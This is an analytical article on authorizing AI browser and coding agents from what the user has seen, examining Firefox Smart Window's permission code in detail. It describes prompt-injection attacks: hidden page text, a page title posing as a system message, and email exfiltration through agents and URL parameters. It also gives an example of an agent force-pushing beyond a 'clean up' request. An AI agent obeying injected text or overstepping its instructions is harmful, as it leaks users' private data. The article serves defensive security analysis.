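# What the user has seen as the basis for authorizing an agent's actions

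## What it means to let a user's view authorize an agent

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act for a user, for example by opening web pages, running commands or sending messages. Authorization is the decision, made by a program or a person, that an action may go ahead. Several browsers and coding tools now base part of this decision on what the user has in view, such as a tab the user named, a link on the screen or a preview the user confirmed. Much of this is implicit consent, which is permission that software infers from what the user did or saw, without asking directly.

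A user has two tabs open, one with a recipe for fish stew and the other with her webmail, where she is signed in. She asks the assistant in the browser's sidebar to compare the recipe with another version on a different site. This is an ordinary request. Mozilla's *Get started with Smart Window*, the help page for a Firefox window type with a built-in assistant, includes "Compare @Tab and @Tab" and "I want to halve this recipe" among its sample prompts.

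It seems safe to let the assistant open the stew recipe, since the user is looking at it and has just asked about it. Whether it may open the other version depends on how she identified that page. If she typed @ and chose its tab from a list, she chose the page herself. If she wrote "the original version" and the recipe page has a link with that label, the page's author chose the address and she only referred to it. The assistant might also run a search and take the top result, or compose an address itself. Her webmail tab is open too, but it has nothing to do with stew, and she has neither mentioned it nor ruled it out. Another of Mozilla's sample prompts, "Compare the headphones I have open", doesn't name any tabs, so an assistant that can answer it has to look through tabs that nobody named, or at least their titles.

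### An agent with the user's logins

It matters who chose the page because the agent is often logged in there as the user. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes a browser agent as a loop in which a program turns the current page into input for the model, the model returns an action such as a click or typing, and the program carries it out in the browser. The browser holds the user's session, which is the cookies and other data that each site uses to recognise her. The agent's requests carry the same cookies as her own, so the mail site treats both as hers.

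Vendors deliberately let agents use the user's logins. In agent mode, ChatGPT can use sites where the user is already signed in, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. Atlas, OpenAI's browser, also has a logged-out mode, in which the agent doesn't use existing cookies and needs specific approval to log in to any account. OpenAI presents that mode as a way to reduce the risk from attackers, but an agent without logins can't do tasks such as answering the user's email.

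Browsers normally separate sites by origin, which is the scheme, host and port of a web address. The same-origin policy stops a script on one origin from reading pages of another, so code on the recipe site cannot read the user's inbox. But an agent can read the recipe in one step and act in the inbox in the next, which makes the agent itself, as Hossen puts it, a channel between origins. Browser makers can't just close that channel because, as Parker (2025) notes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, agents by their nature have to work across sites. His example is an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another.

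The channel becomes dangerous through prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in a page, file or message and follows it as if the user had written it. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests. One email contains instructions, in white text that the agent can see but the user can't, to forward confidential messages to an outside address before drafting the replies.

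The weakness comes from how language models work. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares them with databases, where engineers can separate instructions from data. A language model receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this, and describes the models as an "inherently confusable deputy".

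The phrase goes back to a story that Hossen retells, about a compiler (a program that translates code) with permission to write to a billing file. Whoever ran the compiler could choose the name of its output file, so someone could enter the billing file's name and overwrite it, using permission that only the compiler had. The authority came from one party and the choice of target from another, and nothing checked whether the authority was meant to be used on that target. In the stew case, the user's session gives the agent the power to read her mail, and a sentence on a recipe page could prompt it to do so.

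Researchers have found this in real products. The developer Simon Willison summarised the browser company Brave's work on Comet, an AI browser from Perplexity. When a user asked for a summary of a page, text on that page could lead the agent to the user's emails in another tab. Firefox had a related problem in its chatbot sidebar, a separate feature from Smart Window. In Insinuator's *Vulnerability Disclosure*, the researchers who found the problem describe a user asking for a summary of a long page and the assistant, moments later, sending one of the user's emails to an attacker. CyberInsider's *Firefox AI chatbot feature exposed users to email theft risk* credits Florian Port of the German security firm ERNW with finding the problem in October 2025. Mozilla has since added mitigations, though the researchers think the underlying problem extends beyond Firefox.

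An agent can leak private data by sending an email or, less visibly, by opening a web address that contains the data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how the second kind of leak works. When a browser opens a page, it sends the site the full address, which sites commonly keep in their logs. If injected text gets the agent to load an address that ends with a line from the inbox, the site's owner can read that line in the log. The user may notice nothing, because the request can happen in the background while the software loads an image or previews a link.

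Reading can't count as harmless, because fetching a page can itself leak data through the page's address. Mozilla stresses that the Smart Window assistant can't click buttons, fill out forms or make purchases, and doesn't describe it as acting for the user, but the assistant does fetch pages.

### Between asking every time and never asking

The obvious safeguard is to ask the user. In the stew case, the assistant would ask once before reading the recipe, again before opening the second site, and more times if that site splits its recipe over several pages. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a long time asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that users had to click a lot and, over time, approved actions without paying much attention, a pattern also known as consent fatigue. Anthropic has since changed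 the default on several plans to a mode in which other models vet the agent's actions. One reason it gives in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* is that developers had to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day under the old prompts.

Claude Code also has a setting that turns off every permission prompt, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. OpenAI sees two problems with relying on a fixed list of trusted sites. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors to other sites, so a link that starts at a trusted site can end at an attacker's. The web is also so large that a strict list keeps raising false alarms, and users go back to clicking carelessly. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang, Roesner and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that conventional permission models are inadequate for agents.

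That makes it appealing to rely on what the user has already seen or done, which requires no extra question. Doing so could also fix the fault in the compiler story, because if the user names the target, the target and the authority come from the same person. Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents* describes this approach in Tabstack, a Mozilla service that automates tasks on websites. If the caller supplies the address where a task begins, Tabstack treats that as consent to interact with that site. It doesn't infer consent from an address the agent picks along the way, because the model and the pages it has read influence the pick.

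Rules of this kind come in three main forms:

- Mentioned or open tabs: the agent may read a page because the user is viewing it or has named it in the request, as in Firefox, where Mozilla limits the page-reading tool to addresses the user has "explicitly made available".
- Displayed links: the agent may open an address because a link to it appeared in the chat, where the user could see it.
- Confirmed previews: the agent may send a message, pay or run a command because a confirmation prompt displayed the action and the user approved it.

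A confirmed preview is less implicit than the others because it involves a direct question. It still depends on the user's view, since her "yes" authorizes the action only to the extent that the prompt showed it to her.

Some rules look similar but don't depend on what the user has seen. Under Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation, Claude may open only addresses that the user provided or that earlier searches and fetches returned. This limits where an address can come from but doesn't require anyone to have looked at it.

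### Five conditions

All three forms rely on the same inference, that if something was on her screen, she agreed to it. For that to hold, she must have been shown the thing, noticed it, understood it, and meant it as permission, and the agent must then do that same thing. Some of these conditions depend on others, since nobody can notice what never appeared. But the inference can fail at any one of them, and each of these failures could occur in the stew case.

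Suppose the page with the other recipe contains a line of white text on a white background. The user named the page herself and read it carefully from top to bottom, but she could not see that line. The agent does read it, so her permission for the page now covers words she never saw. Mozilla fixed this weakness in Tabstack after Brave reported it in May 2026.

Now suppose everything is visible. The assistant finishes its comparison and lists nine source links below it in plain blue type. The user reads the cooking times and goes to find a pan without noticing any of the links. Software that logs displayed links has still added all nine addresses to its record.

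Or she does look, and sees a link that begins with the name of a cooking site and ends in a long string of characters. She takes the string for clutter because web addresses often contain such strings, but it is the subject line of an email, lightly disguised. She has read the link but doesn't understand that opening it would send the whole string to the site. Confirmation prompts have the same weakness, perhaps to a greater degree. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person who approves an agent's action has only the dialog to judge it by. If the dialog is vague or misleading, the person has nothing else to check.

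The webmail tab fails as authorization for a different reason. She can see it, knows what is in it, and may well know that the assistant can read open tabs. But she left it open because she is waiting for a reply from a plumber, not to give permission. Requests in words can fall short in the same way. In an example from Anthropic, a programmer tells Claude Code to "clean up the PR", a proposed change to shared code, and the agent tries to force-push, which overwrites history on the shared copy. The programmer asked for a cleanup but didn't ask for the history to be overwritten. Anthropic calls signals like this "approval-shaped evidence", and its own checking model tends to accept them too readily.

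In the remaining case, the user sees, understands and approves one action, but the agent does another. She allows the assistant to open an address at a site she trusts, and the site forwards it somewhere else. Or a more capable agent offers to email the comparison to her sister and displays the message with the right recipient. She approves it, but a script on the page changes the recipient before the agent presses send. She could not have prevented either change by being more careful. Irshad and colleagues want the browser to check the action again when it runs, to catch such changes.

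Software can readily check only two of these conditions. A browser can record, at least in principle, that it drew a link on the screen, and it can compare the action about to run with the one in the preview. Clicks and typing are only indirect evidence of whether the user noticed, understood and meant it. The following sections test all five conditions, first against the rules in shipped browsers and coding agents, then against deceptive displays and experiments on what people take in from approval prompts.

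## Taking permission from a user's gesture or from what is on screen

The idea that choosing something can also grant access to it is much older than AI agents. Its most familiar use is the file picker, the window where people select a file to open or upload.

Suppose the user wants to post a photograph of her stew on the recipe site. The site's code starts with no access to the files on her computer. When she presses the upload button, the site can only have the browser open a file picker, which the browser or operating system draws and the site can't see into. She selects the photograph, and the site receives that one file and no information about what else is in the folder. Selecting the photograph also gives the site permission to read it, so she doesn't have to answer a separate permission prompt.

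Desktop programs long used the same window less safely. Yee's *Aligning Security and Usability* (2004) explains that a program could already open any of the user's files, and the picker merely gave it a file name. Yee proposed removing that general access and having the picker return a file handle, a reference that lets the program open only the chosen file. The user would notice no difference. Mac OS X Lion and Windows 8 had adopted this approach for picking files by 2012, according to *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012). The handle also fixes the fault in the compiler story, because it both identifies the chosen file and gives the program the right to open it.

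Yee calls this security by designation. The alternative is security by admonition, in which the system warns the user or asks her to confirm when a program tries something risky. Because the system can't determine exactly what she finds acceptable, it will give some needless warnings and miss some necessary ones. She may also lack the context to answer a request that the program started, whereas with designation she started it herself and knows why. Yee therefore advises designers tempted to ask "Is this action acceptable?" to work out how the action was specified and trace it back to something the user did.

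The same approach could cover email. If picking a name from the system's address book gave a program permission to email only that person, a worm without such permission couldn't mail itself to new victims. Yee accepts that the approach doesn't fit some programs, such as a search tool that needs access to the whole disk.

A gesture can still grant authority the user didn't mean to give. Double-clicking an email attachment could open a document or launch a program, so a user who clicked the right icon, wanting only to read something, could let a worm take over her computer. One of Yee's guidelines is that authority should pass only through an "explicit user action understood to imply granting", which is close to the condition that the user must mean her act as permission.

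Links are a harder case. When someone clicks a link in an email forged to look like it came from a bank, the sender has specified the address. Yee finds no act of designation by the user to infer permission from, and relies on warnings instead.

### Buttons that only the system can draw

Roesner and colleagues extended designation from files to cameras, location, the clipboard and text messages. Their operating system draws buttons, which they call access control gadgets, inside an app's window. The app chooses where the camera button goes. When the user presses it, a trusted part of the system takes the picture and passes it to the app. The app never controls the camera, so it can't keep the permission and use it later, when the camera points at something else. For a longer task such as navigation, access lasts until the user ends it or closes the app.

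This only works if the press is good evidence of what the user wanted, so the system has to guarantee several things about the button:

- The app can't change how the button looks, beyond a few fixed options such as colour and size.
- The button works only while all of it is visible. If something covers a corner, the system greys it out.
- It must have been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so that an app can't slip it under a finger that is already coming down. This is one form of clickjacking, in which a program tricks someone into clicking something they didn't intend to.
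- The press must come from a real mouse, keyboard or touchscreen. Apps can't generate one.
- The permission must go to the app the user has in mind. By default, an advert inside a news page can't include a location button, since readers might think it belonged to the news site.

A counterfeit button is less of a worry, because pressing it grants nothing.

The researchers also tested what happens without the first guarantee. An earlier research system had let apps draw their own copy and paste buttons, while the system controlled the cursor. In the test, text beside the cursor correctly stated what each button did, but some buttons had false labels. Of the 139 people in the study, 61% said they hadn't noticed the cursor text. Among those who had, only 44% said they noticed that it sometimes contradicted the button. People mostly went by the button's label, and the false buttons succeeded in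 87% of attack trials. Mentioning the cursor text in the instructions made no significant difference.

The rest of the evaluation was more favourable. Roesner and colleagues reviewed 631 known security flaws in Chrome and Firefox and picked out those involving access to the user's own data and devices. They judged that their design would rule out 36 of 44 such flaws in Chrome and 25 of 26 in Firefox. These figures come from analysing the flaws, so they are weaker evidence of how well the prototype would withstand a determined attacker.

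They also examined 100 popular Android apps. Of the 143 uses of sensitive resources they found, 62% followed directly from something the user did, and 91 of the apps needed no other kind of access. With some redesign, only five would need permanent access. In a survey of 186 people, most respondents thought an app couldn't use the camera or send a text message before they pressed the relevant button, and that it shouldn't be able to. However, most thought apps could access their location without a press, though most also thought a press should be required.

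A user can press an authentic button without meaning to grant permission. The researchers give the example of a tic-tac-toe game that uses location buttons as its circles, so the player presses them only to make a move. The design also doesn't help someone who mistakes a malicious app for Facebook.

A click that isn't tied to a specific button is even weaker evidence of permission. Adobe's Flash browser plug-in at one point required a click or keystroke before it allowed certain operations. Roesner and colleagues object that people click for many unrelated reasons. *AWare*, a paper on apps that misuse microphones and other sensors, describes a similar weakness in systems that authorize whichever request comes right after a click. A malicious app can exploit a click the user meant for another app by making its request first.

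Android 17 has a button much like the ones Roesner and colleagues proposed. It gives an app the user's precise location for one session. Google (2026) argues that people make clearer choices when they decide at the moment they act. App developers can change the button's colours and shape and pick its label from a fixed list, but they can't remove or alter the location icon (Help Net Security, *Android 17 tweaks location privacy with one-time access*). The system also limits how far the touch area can extend around the button (Google, *Request session-based location access with the location button*). On older versions of Android, pressing the button brings up the ordinary permission prompt.

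### What people expect of an app they can see

A system can also take permission from what is on the screen, which requires nothing from the user. The best evidence on how people regard this comes from phones. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their main phones for a week. The recruitment advert didn't mention privacy or security. At the time, Android granted permissions when the user installed an app, and the app could use them at any point afterwards.

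The phones logged 27 million requests for protected resources. They also took occasional screenshots when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions, such as reading the user's location or text messages. At the end of the week, participants looked at some of their own screenshots and guessed from five options what the app had been doing. They then learned the answer, rated on a five-point scale how much they had expected it, and said whether they would have prevented it.

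Participants would have blocked 149 of the 423 requests, or 35%. Their answers depended partly on whether the app making the request was on screen at the time:

| | App visible | App not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Requests participants judged | 243 | 180 |
| Would have blocked | 29% | 43% |
| Average expectation (5 = most expected) | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Correctly identified the request | 44% | 29% |

The differences in blocking and in expectation were statistically significant, so people do seem to give more leeway to an app they can see. But they would still have refused more than a quarter of the requests from visible apps. Seeing that an app was running also told them rather little about what it was doing. They failed to identify what visible apps were accessing more than half the time, when random guessing would have failed four times in five.

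The participants' reasons support the same conclusion. They saw about half of the requests they wanted to block as unrelated to the app's purpose. One participant wrote, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am." The sample is small, and the participants were judging accesses that had already happened, so they might decide differently if refusing had real consequences.

About 75% of the permission requests came when nothing on the phone indicated that the app was running, and 60% came when the screen was off. Android's GPS icon appeared for 0.04% of location requests. Wijesekera and colleagues doubt that asking once, on first use, is enough, because a user may agree while using an app and later be surprised that the access continues in the background.

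### Predicting the answer from context

Asking every time wasn't practical either, because apps in the 2015 study used the sensitive permissions about 213 times an hour on each phone. The researchers therefore tried to predict the user's answer. For *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) followed 131 Android users for an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone asked whether they would have allowed an access that had just taken place. Participants wanted to deny 60% of the 4,224 requests, compared with 35% in the earlier study, though the mix of requests was different and more than half now concerned Wi-Fi information that can reveal a phone's location.

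Visibility mattered to only some participants. The researchers classed 53% as Defaulters, who either allowed nearly everything or denied nearly everything. The other 47%, the Contextuals, varied their answers, and the app's visibility had a significant effect on them. The split partly follows from the definitions, since someone who always gives the same answer can't be responding to context. Still, a rule that treats visibility as permission would be wrong most of the time for a user who wants to refuse nearly everything.

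Android's newer policy, which asks on first use and reuses that answer, matched participants' later answers about 84% of the time, but only 64% of the time for Contextuals. In a simulation, asking again whenever an app's visibility changed led to more prompts without improving accuracy.

A statistical model that combined visibility with the user's earlier answers in similar situations did better. After 12 prompts, it predicted 96.8% of decisions correctly. Without any answers from the user, its accuracy was 66.6%, and 56.2% for Contextuals, which is not much better than chance. So most of the improvement came from what the user had told the system. The researchers also assumed that no app would try to manipulate the model, which is a large assumption to carry over to agents because they read text from strangers.

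Wijesekera and colleagues also object to system-drawn buttons. They consider it practically impossible to require a gesture for each access, because apps access sensitive resources so frequently, and often legitimately without the user initiating it. This seems to conflict with the finding that 91 of 100 apps could manage with access tied to user actions, but the two groups counted different things. Roesner and colleagues explored each app's menus to see what access its features needed, while Wijesekera and colleagues logged every request the apps actually made. Some of the background requests may have been unnecessary, and blocking those would be a benefit of the buttons. But a backup program or an app that filters incoming messages has to work when nobody is pressing anything, and so does an agent in the middle of a long task.

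Researchers have since applied prediction to agents. Wu and colleagues had 205 people decide what data an imagined assistant could share in various scenarios, then trained a model to predict their choices. Given a user's earlier decisions, the model was right 85.1% of the time, or wrong about once in seven decisions. Without them, it was right 66.9% of the time. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems for agents and found five that predict the rules from context, typically including the user's request, without having the user specify any.

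Such a prediction can spare the user many questions, but it is still a guess about what she would have said. When it is wrong, she has no chance to correct it before the data is gone.

### What the user does and what the screen does

A gesture is something the user does, so if a system protects its buttons well, a press is strong evidence that the user made it and was aiming for that button. A record that a link was on screen describes only the screen and gives no information about the user, who may have been in another room.

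It also matters who can produce the evidence. An app in Roesner and colleagues' system can't press its own button, but programs put things on the screen all the time. If being on screen counts as permission, a program can authorize its own next step.

Mentioning a tab is close to picking a file, since the browser draws the list and the user chooses from it. The comparison is imperfect because a page may contain hidden text or change after the user chooses it, and choosing a page doesn't mean choosing the links on it.

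Confirming a preview is also a gesture, but the agent picks the recipient and writes the message, and the user accepts or refuses. In Yee's terms this is admonition, because the program starts the request. A preview's one advantage over a mention is that the user knows she is being asked for permission.

The open webmail tab is a weaker sign of permission, because the user didn't open it for the assistant. The Android results suggest she might object less to the assistant reading it than to something hidden, but might well still refuse.

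A displayed link is the weakest sign of the user's permission, because it can appear without her doing anything. Even if she clicks it, someone else chose the address.

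## Mentioned and open tabs: how Firefox decides which pages its assistant may read

Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can check how the Smart Window assistant gets permission to read a page. Mozilla has built two mechanisms for this. One is a ledger, a list of web addresses that Firefox treats as trusted in a tab or a conversation, with a policy against opening any address not on the list. The other is a pair of flags that record whether a conversation contains private data and whether it contains text from strangers.

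The policy comes closer to treating what the user has seen as permission, and it includes Mozilla's phrase "explicitly made available". But in the spring 2026 code, the tool that reads pages uses the flags and a looser list of addresses instead of the policy.

At that point the assistant had five tools. It could list open tabs, search the browsing history, read pages, run a web search, and retrieve "memories", short notes about the user's interests. According to Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice*, the assistant can also close or organise tabs if the user asks.

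### The ledger

Firefox keeps a separate ledger for each tab. Each entry has an address and an expiry time. According to comments in Mozilla's code, the ledger starts from page metadata, which is information that a page's author includes for browsers, search engines and social networks. The metadata can include the author's preferred address for the page, called the canonical address, and another address for sharing. Readers don't normally see either address on the page.

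A page's author writes its metadata, so a page could list an address on someone else's site. Mozilla's December 2025 code has a function to guard against this by checking that two addresses share the part of the domain name that an owner registers. With that check, the stew page could add another page from its own site to the ledger, but not one from the user's bank. The spring 2026 version of the file lacks the function, but a comment at the top still lists the check, so Mozilla may have moved it elsewhere.

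Firefox normalizes each address before storing or comparing it, so that trivial differences don't prevent a match:

- It rejects anything that isn't an ordinary web address starting with http or https.
- It ignores capital letters in the host name and drops the port number if it is the default one.
- It drops the fragment, the part after a # sign that points to a place within the page.
- It removes common tracking parameters, such as those starting with "utm_" that newsletters add to their links.
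- It sorts the remaining parameters alphabetically.

If the user opened the stew recipe from a newsletter and the assistant requests the plain address, the two addresses still match because the check ignores tracking parameters. But injected text might get the assistant to put private data in a "utm_" parameter, and the address would still match a trusted one. In the December version, the check returned only yes or no, so the calling program could then open the full address, including the private data. The spring version returns the cleaned address, which is safer to open.

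An entry lasts for 30 minutes, and adding the same address again restarts the 30 minutes. Each tab's ledger holds up to 1,000 addresses, to limit memory use. According to the comments, Firefox also typically clears a tab's ledger when the user moves to another page or closes the tab. Firefox doesn't save the ledger to disk, so a restart empties it.

If the user cooks for 40 minutes and then asks another question about the stew, the recipe's address may have expired from the ledger even though the page stayed on her screen, unless Firefox has added it again.

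To check a request, Firefox merges the current tab's ledger with those of any tabs the user mentioned. It uses the merged list only for that request. If the user is looking at the recipe and mentions no other tab, the list contains the recipe page's addresses. Her webmail is in a different tab, so its address isn't on the list.

### A mention that lasts for the whole conversation

In December 2025, a mention applied to only one request. If the user mentioned the recipe tab, moved to another tab and asked a follow-up question without mentioning the recipe tab again, the merged list no longer included it.

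The spring 2026 version adds a list for the whole conversation. When the user mentions a page, Firefox puts the page's address on this list and includes it in every later merge. The address doesn't expire, even if the user closes the tab. Mozilla added the list to its code between late February and 20 March 2026.

In a comment, Mozilla's developers call the lack of an expiry "appropriate because @mention is explicit user consent". They have a point, since the user picks the page herself, and mentioning it again with every question would be tedious. But she specifies only which page she means, not how long the permission should last, and the page may change after she mentions it. If she mentions her webmail to ask about one message, the same address may show different messages an hour later.

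### A policy that the page-reading tool doesn't use

Mozilla's "block-unseen-links" policy applies to the page-reading tool. Its stated purpose is to "prevent tools from accessing URLs not in trusted page context". If any address in a request is missing from the merged list, the policy blocks the whole request and gives the reason "URL not in selected request context". Mozilla's policy file has it switched on.

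If the check itself breaks, Firefox refuses the request. Developers can turn off all the checks with a hidden setting, which Mozilla intends for development and emergencies.

None of this has any effect unless the code that runs the tool calls the check, and in January 2026 it didn't. The tool's description included an instruction to request only addresses that exactly matched one in the conversation, but if the model requested a different address, Mozilla's code loaded that page in the background without checking it. The security layer was not yet connected to the assistant. In *AI Window Security Layer tests from xpcshell to mochitests*, a task for Mozilla's developers, rconcepcion planned to test whether the policy worked during real tool use once the two were connected, but later closed the task in favour of newer security work.

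By March, Mozilla's code was passing the two flags to the page-reading tool, but not a list of mentioned pages. The later spring version passes both the flags and the list. But Mozilla doesn't request a check against the policy in either the file that defines the tool or the file that runs it.

The protections that Mozilla lists for users fit this reading of the code. Mozilla's *Is Smart Window safe and private* describes three measures against prompt injection:

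- limiting the places where injected text can get in, for example by shortening tab titles
- labelling a conversation when it involves untrusted content or private data, so that Firefox knows when to restrict the assistant
- using techniques to distinguish instructions from data

The second measure corresponds to the flags. None of the three measures limits the assistant to reading pages the user has seen.

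The ledger and the policy were still in Mozilla's code in August 2026. The chat display also uses trusted addresses from the ledger to check links. Mozilla has kept changing the assistant, and in a later version of the code the file of tools has grown to about 73 kilobytes, so the tool's rules may have changed too.

The difference between the policy and the code matters most for pages that are open but that the user hasn't mentioned:

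| Page the assistant asks for | Under the policy | In the spring 2026 tool, with both flags raised |
|---|---|---|
| The current tab | Allow | Allow |
| A page the user mentioned | Allow | Allow |
| Another open tab | Refuse | Allow |
| A page from a history search | Refuse | Allow |
| Any other address | Refuse | Refuse |

If either flag is not set, the tool allows all five, so the assistant can read the user's webmail while she is looking at the recipe, which the policy would have prevented.

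### Two flags and a decision table

Firefox sets the private-data flag when a tool returns information about the user, such as their open tabs, history or memories. It sets the untrusted-input flag when text from a web page or search results enters the conversation.

Any web page raises both flags, even a recipe. Its text is untrusted because anyone could have written it. Firefox also treats the page as private because it loads pages with the user's cookies, so a site may show her things other visitors don't see.

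To steal data through a web address, an attacker needs private data in the conversation, a way to give the model instructions, and a way to get the data out. The instructions have to arrive in text from strangers, and the data leaves when the assistant opens an address containing it. Firefox therefore lets the assistant open new addresses until the conversation contains both private data and text from strangers.

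Firefox can't lower a flag once it has raised it. Mozilla's developers explain that this stops a later tool call from accidentally undoing a warning raised by an earlier one. The rule also suits language models, which typically receive the earlier conversation again with each new question, so an instruction hidden in the recipe could still affect the model several questions later. Firefox saves the flags with the conversation, so closing and reopening the conversation doesn't reset them. However, conversations from before Mozilla began saving the flags reopen with both flags down, even if they contain text from web pages.

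New flags don't take effect until the whole batch of tool calls has finished. If they took effect immediately and the model asked for two recipe pages at once, whichever page loaded first might block the other, and the result would depend on connection speed. Waiting is also fairly safe, because the model chose both addresses before reading either page, so neither page could have influenced the choice. In spring 2026, Firefox still ran only one tool call at a time, but a single call to the page-reading tool could request several pages.

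Mozilla's developers put the resulting rule in a table inside the code:

| What the conversation contains | Open tabs | Mentioned pages | Any other address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data only | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Untrusted text only | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Private data and untrusted text | Allow | Allow | Block |

In the stew case, the rule works like this:

1. The user asks the assistant to compare the stew recipe with "the original version", which the recipe page links to. Firefox makes a list of her open tabs and of any pages she has mentioned.
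2. The model asks for the recipe. Because the page is already open, Firefox takes the text from the tab, up to about 10,000 characters, without contacting the site.
3. Both flags go up when the tool call ends.
4. The model asks for the original version, whose address it has found on the recipe page. The user hasn't opened or mentioned that page, so Firefox refuses and tells the model that the conversation contains untrusted and private content.

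The user can get past the refusal by opening the page in a tab or mentioning it, so the choice of page is hers again. If she had mentioned both pages in her request, the assistant could have read both from the start. If the assistant had run a web search instead, the results would have set both flags, and it couldn't have opened the top result without her help.

In practice, the two flags work almost like one. None of the five tools raises the untrusted-input flag without also raising the private-data flag, so the middle row of Mozilla's table should rarely apply. Firefox also calls the tab-listing tool at the start of every request, which is enough to queue the private-data flag to be raised. For the most part, the assistant can open addresses it chooses itself only until it has read its first page or set of search results.

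Firefox refuses the request whether or not the model recognises an attack. In *Create end-to-end tool calling tests with a mocked LLM call and response*, gregtatum added tests for Firefox 153 that replace the model with a script, since a real model may respond differently each time. In the proposal's example, which is close to the stew case, a user asks for a summary of a page, the scripted model requests an address that isn't allowed, and the test passes if Firefox rejects the request. This lets the developers check whether the rule holds even if an attacker fully controls the model.

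### A page title that made the assistant open an article

Before Mozilla adopted the flags, a page could get the assistant to open an address with almost no involvement from the user. *get_page_content tool should not be able to make arbitrary requests* (gregtatum, early 2026) describes a test page with no content except a long title. The title was written to look like a system message requesting a particular news article. When the tester opened the page in Smart Window and sent the assistant only a caret (^), the assistant loaded the article.

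This report, bug 2018048, shows that the tool did not need the user's permission. The tester had not asked for anything, and the article's address came from whoever wrote the title. gregtatum had expected a reply like "sorry I couldn't access that page".

Mozilla closed the bug as "WONTFIX". gregtatum's closing comment explains that the assistant can make such requests "with the proper security flags", and that the work would continue under another bug. The developers no longer aimed to prevent all arbitrary requests, only those made when the flags indicated a risk.

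The later code would probably stop this test, because Firefox now cuts titles to 100 characters and the article's address came after that point. A shorter title and address could still fit within the limit. Firefox doesn't set the untrusted-input flag for a truncated title, so if the conversation contained no other text from strangers, the table would allow the request.

Mozilla made this exception deliberately, because titles come up in chats so often that raising the flag for each one would leave the assistant unable to open much. In a comment, the developers acknowledge that short titles "limit (but do not remove)" the opportunity for prompt injection. The code also puts titles in quotation marks and labels them "Untrusted webpage data", and the developers instruct the model how to treat such text. The label helps only if the model responds to it, whereas a refusal by the browser works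 either way.

The limit applies to each title separately. The assistant can list 15 tabs at a time, so the list could contain 1,500 characters written by other people, although an attacker would need to control several of the tabs to use most of that space.

ERNW researchers also used page titles to attack Firefox's separate chatbot sidebar. CyberInsider reported that they hid their instructions in a long title that the browser tab cut short, so the user was unlikely to see them. Mozilla again responded by limiting the title length.

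### Pages that count as seen though nobody looked

Despite the name "block-unseen-links", the policy and the tool code check whether an address is on a list, not whether the user has seen it. An address can get onto the list without the user seeing it. For example, the ledger can include addresses from page metadata that no reader of the page would see.

Open tabs are not much better evidence of what the user has seen. Mozilla's developers note that some people have thousands of tabs open. The tab-listing tool gives the model only the 15 most recently viewed tabs, but the page-reading tool searches every tab in every Smart Window. If the model has the address of a tab the user last looked at a month ago, it can read that tab as freely as the one she is looking at now.

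Even the list of mentioned pages contains pages the user didn't mention. The list is named "mentionedUrls" in the page-reading tool's code, with a comment that these addresses "have been added by the user". But the list Firefox passes to the tool also includes open tabs and results from history searches. Firefox also uses this list to check the sources cited in the assistant's answers, where it makes sense to include everything the assistant has found. Because Firefox uses the same list for permission, it treats all those pages as if the user had mentioned them.

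If the assistant searches the user's history for "stew", it gets back up to 15 pages and can load any of them in the background, even if both flags are up. Mozilla's privacy notice says the assistant may open pages from the history in this way. The assistant needs to do so when the user asks about a recipe she saw yesterday and can't remember where. But the model chooses the search terms, possibly after reading text from an attacker, and the user may not know which pages it found. Firefox does rebuild the list for each new request, so these extra permissions don't last for the whole conversation, as permission from a mention does.

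The webmail tab is the clearest case of the table permitting something the user hasn't agreed to. Text hidden in the recipe could prompt the assistant to read the inbox, and the table would allow it because the tab is open. Mozilla's developers reason, correctly, that reading an open tab can't leak data to a website because it involves no new request to one. But the tab's text still leaves the user's computer, because the assistant sends it to a Mozilla server, which forwards it to the company that runs the model. Mozilla hides the user's IP address from that company, but an email may well contain the user's name.

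According to the privacy notice, the user can exclude a page by deleting it from her history or bookmarks, or by closing the tab if the assistant is searching only open tabs. Moving her webmail to a classic Firefox window would also exclude the open tab, since the tool covers only tabs in Smart Windows. But the assistant's history search includes classic windows, so the assistant might still find the mail page in her history and load it in the background with her cookies.

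In all these cases, Firefox treats the user's failure to close or delete something as permission to read it. An open tab only loosely meets the first of the five conditions for a view to count as permission, since the page was available to look at. It is no evidence that the user recently noticed the page, understood that the assistant could read it, or meant to allow that. A mention is much better evidence, at least of which page the user had in mind.

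Even then, the assistant may read the wrong page. Firefox's containers feature lets someone sign in to the same site with a work account in one tab and a personal account in another. But Firefox finds tabs by address alone, as developers discuss in gregtatum, *Ensure tool call respect the principals when fetching a URL*, a bug report that Mozilla left open. A user who asks about her work tab could therefore get an answer based on her personal one. The list users pick from when mentioning a tab doesn't distinguish containers either. One commenter called the matching "mostly fine", and the developers decided that the first version didn't need a fix.

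They did fix a similar problem in Firefox 150 and 151. The assistant checked which tab was current several times while preparing an answer, so it could pick up information from an adjacent tab. In *fetching ai response inconsistently checks adjacent tab at various times*, Mardak warned that Firefox might send or save the wrong page's information.

### What the rule prevents, and the exception for web search

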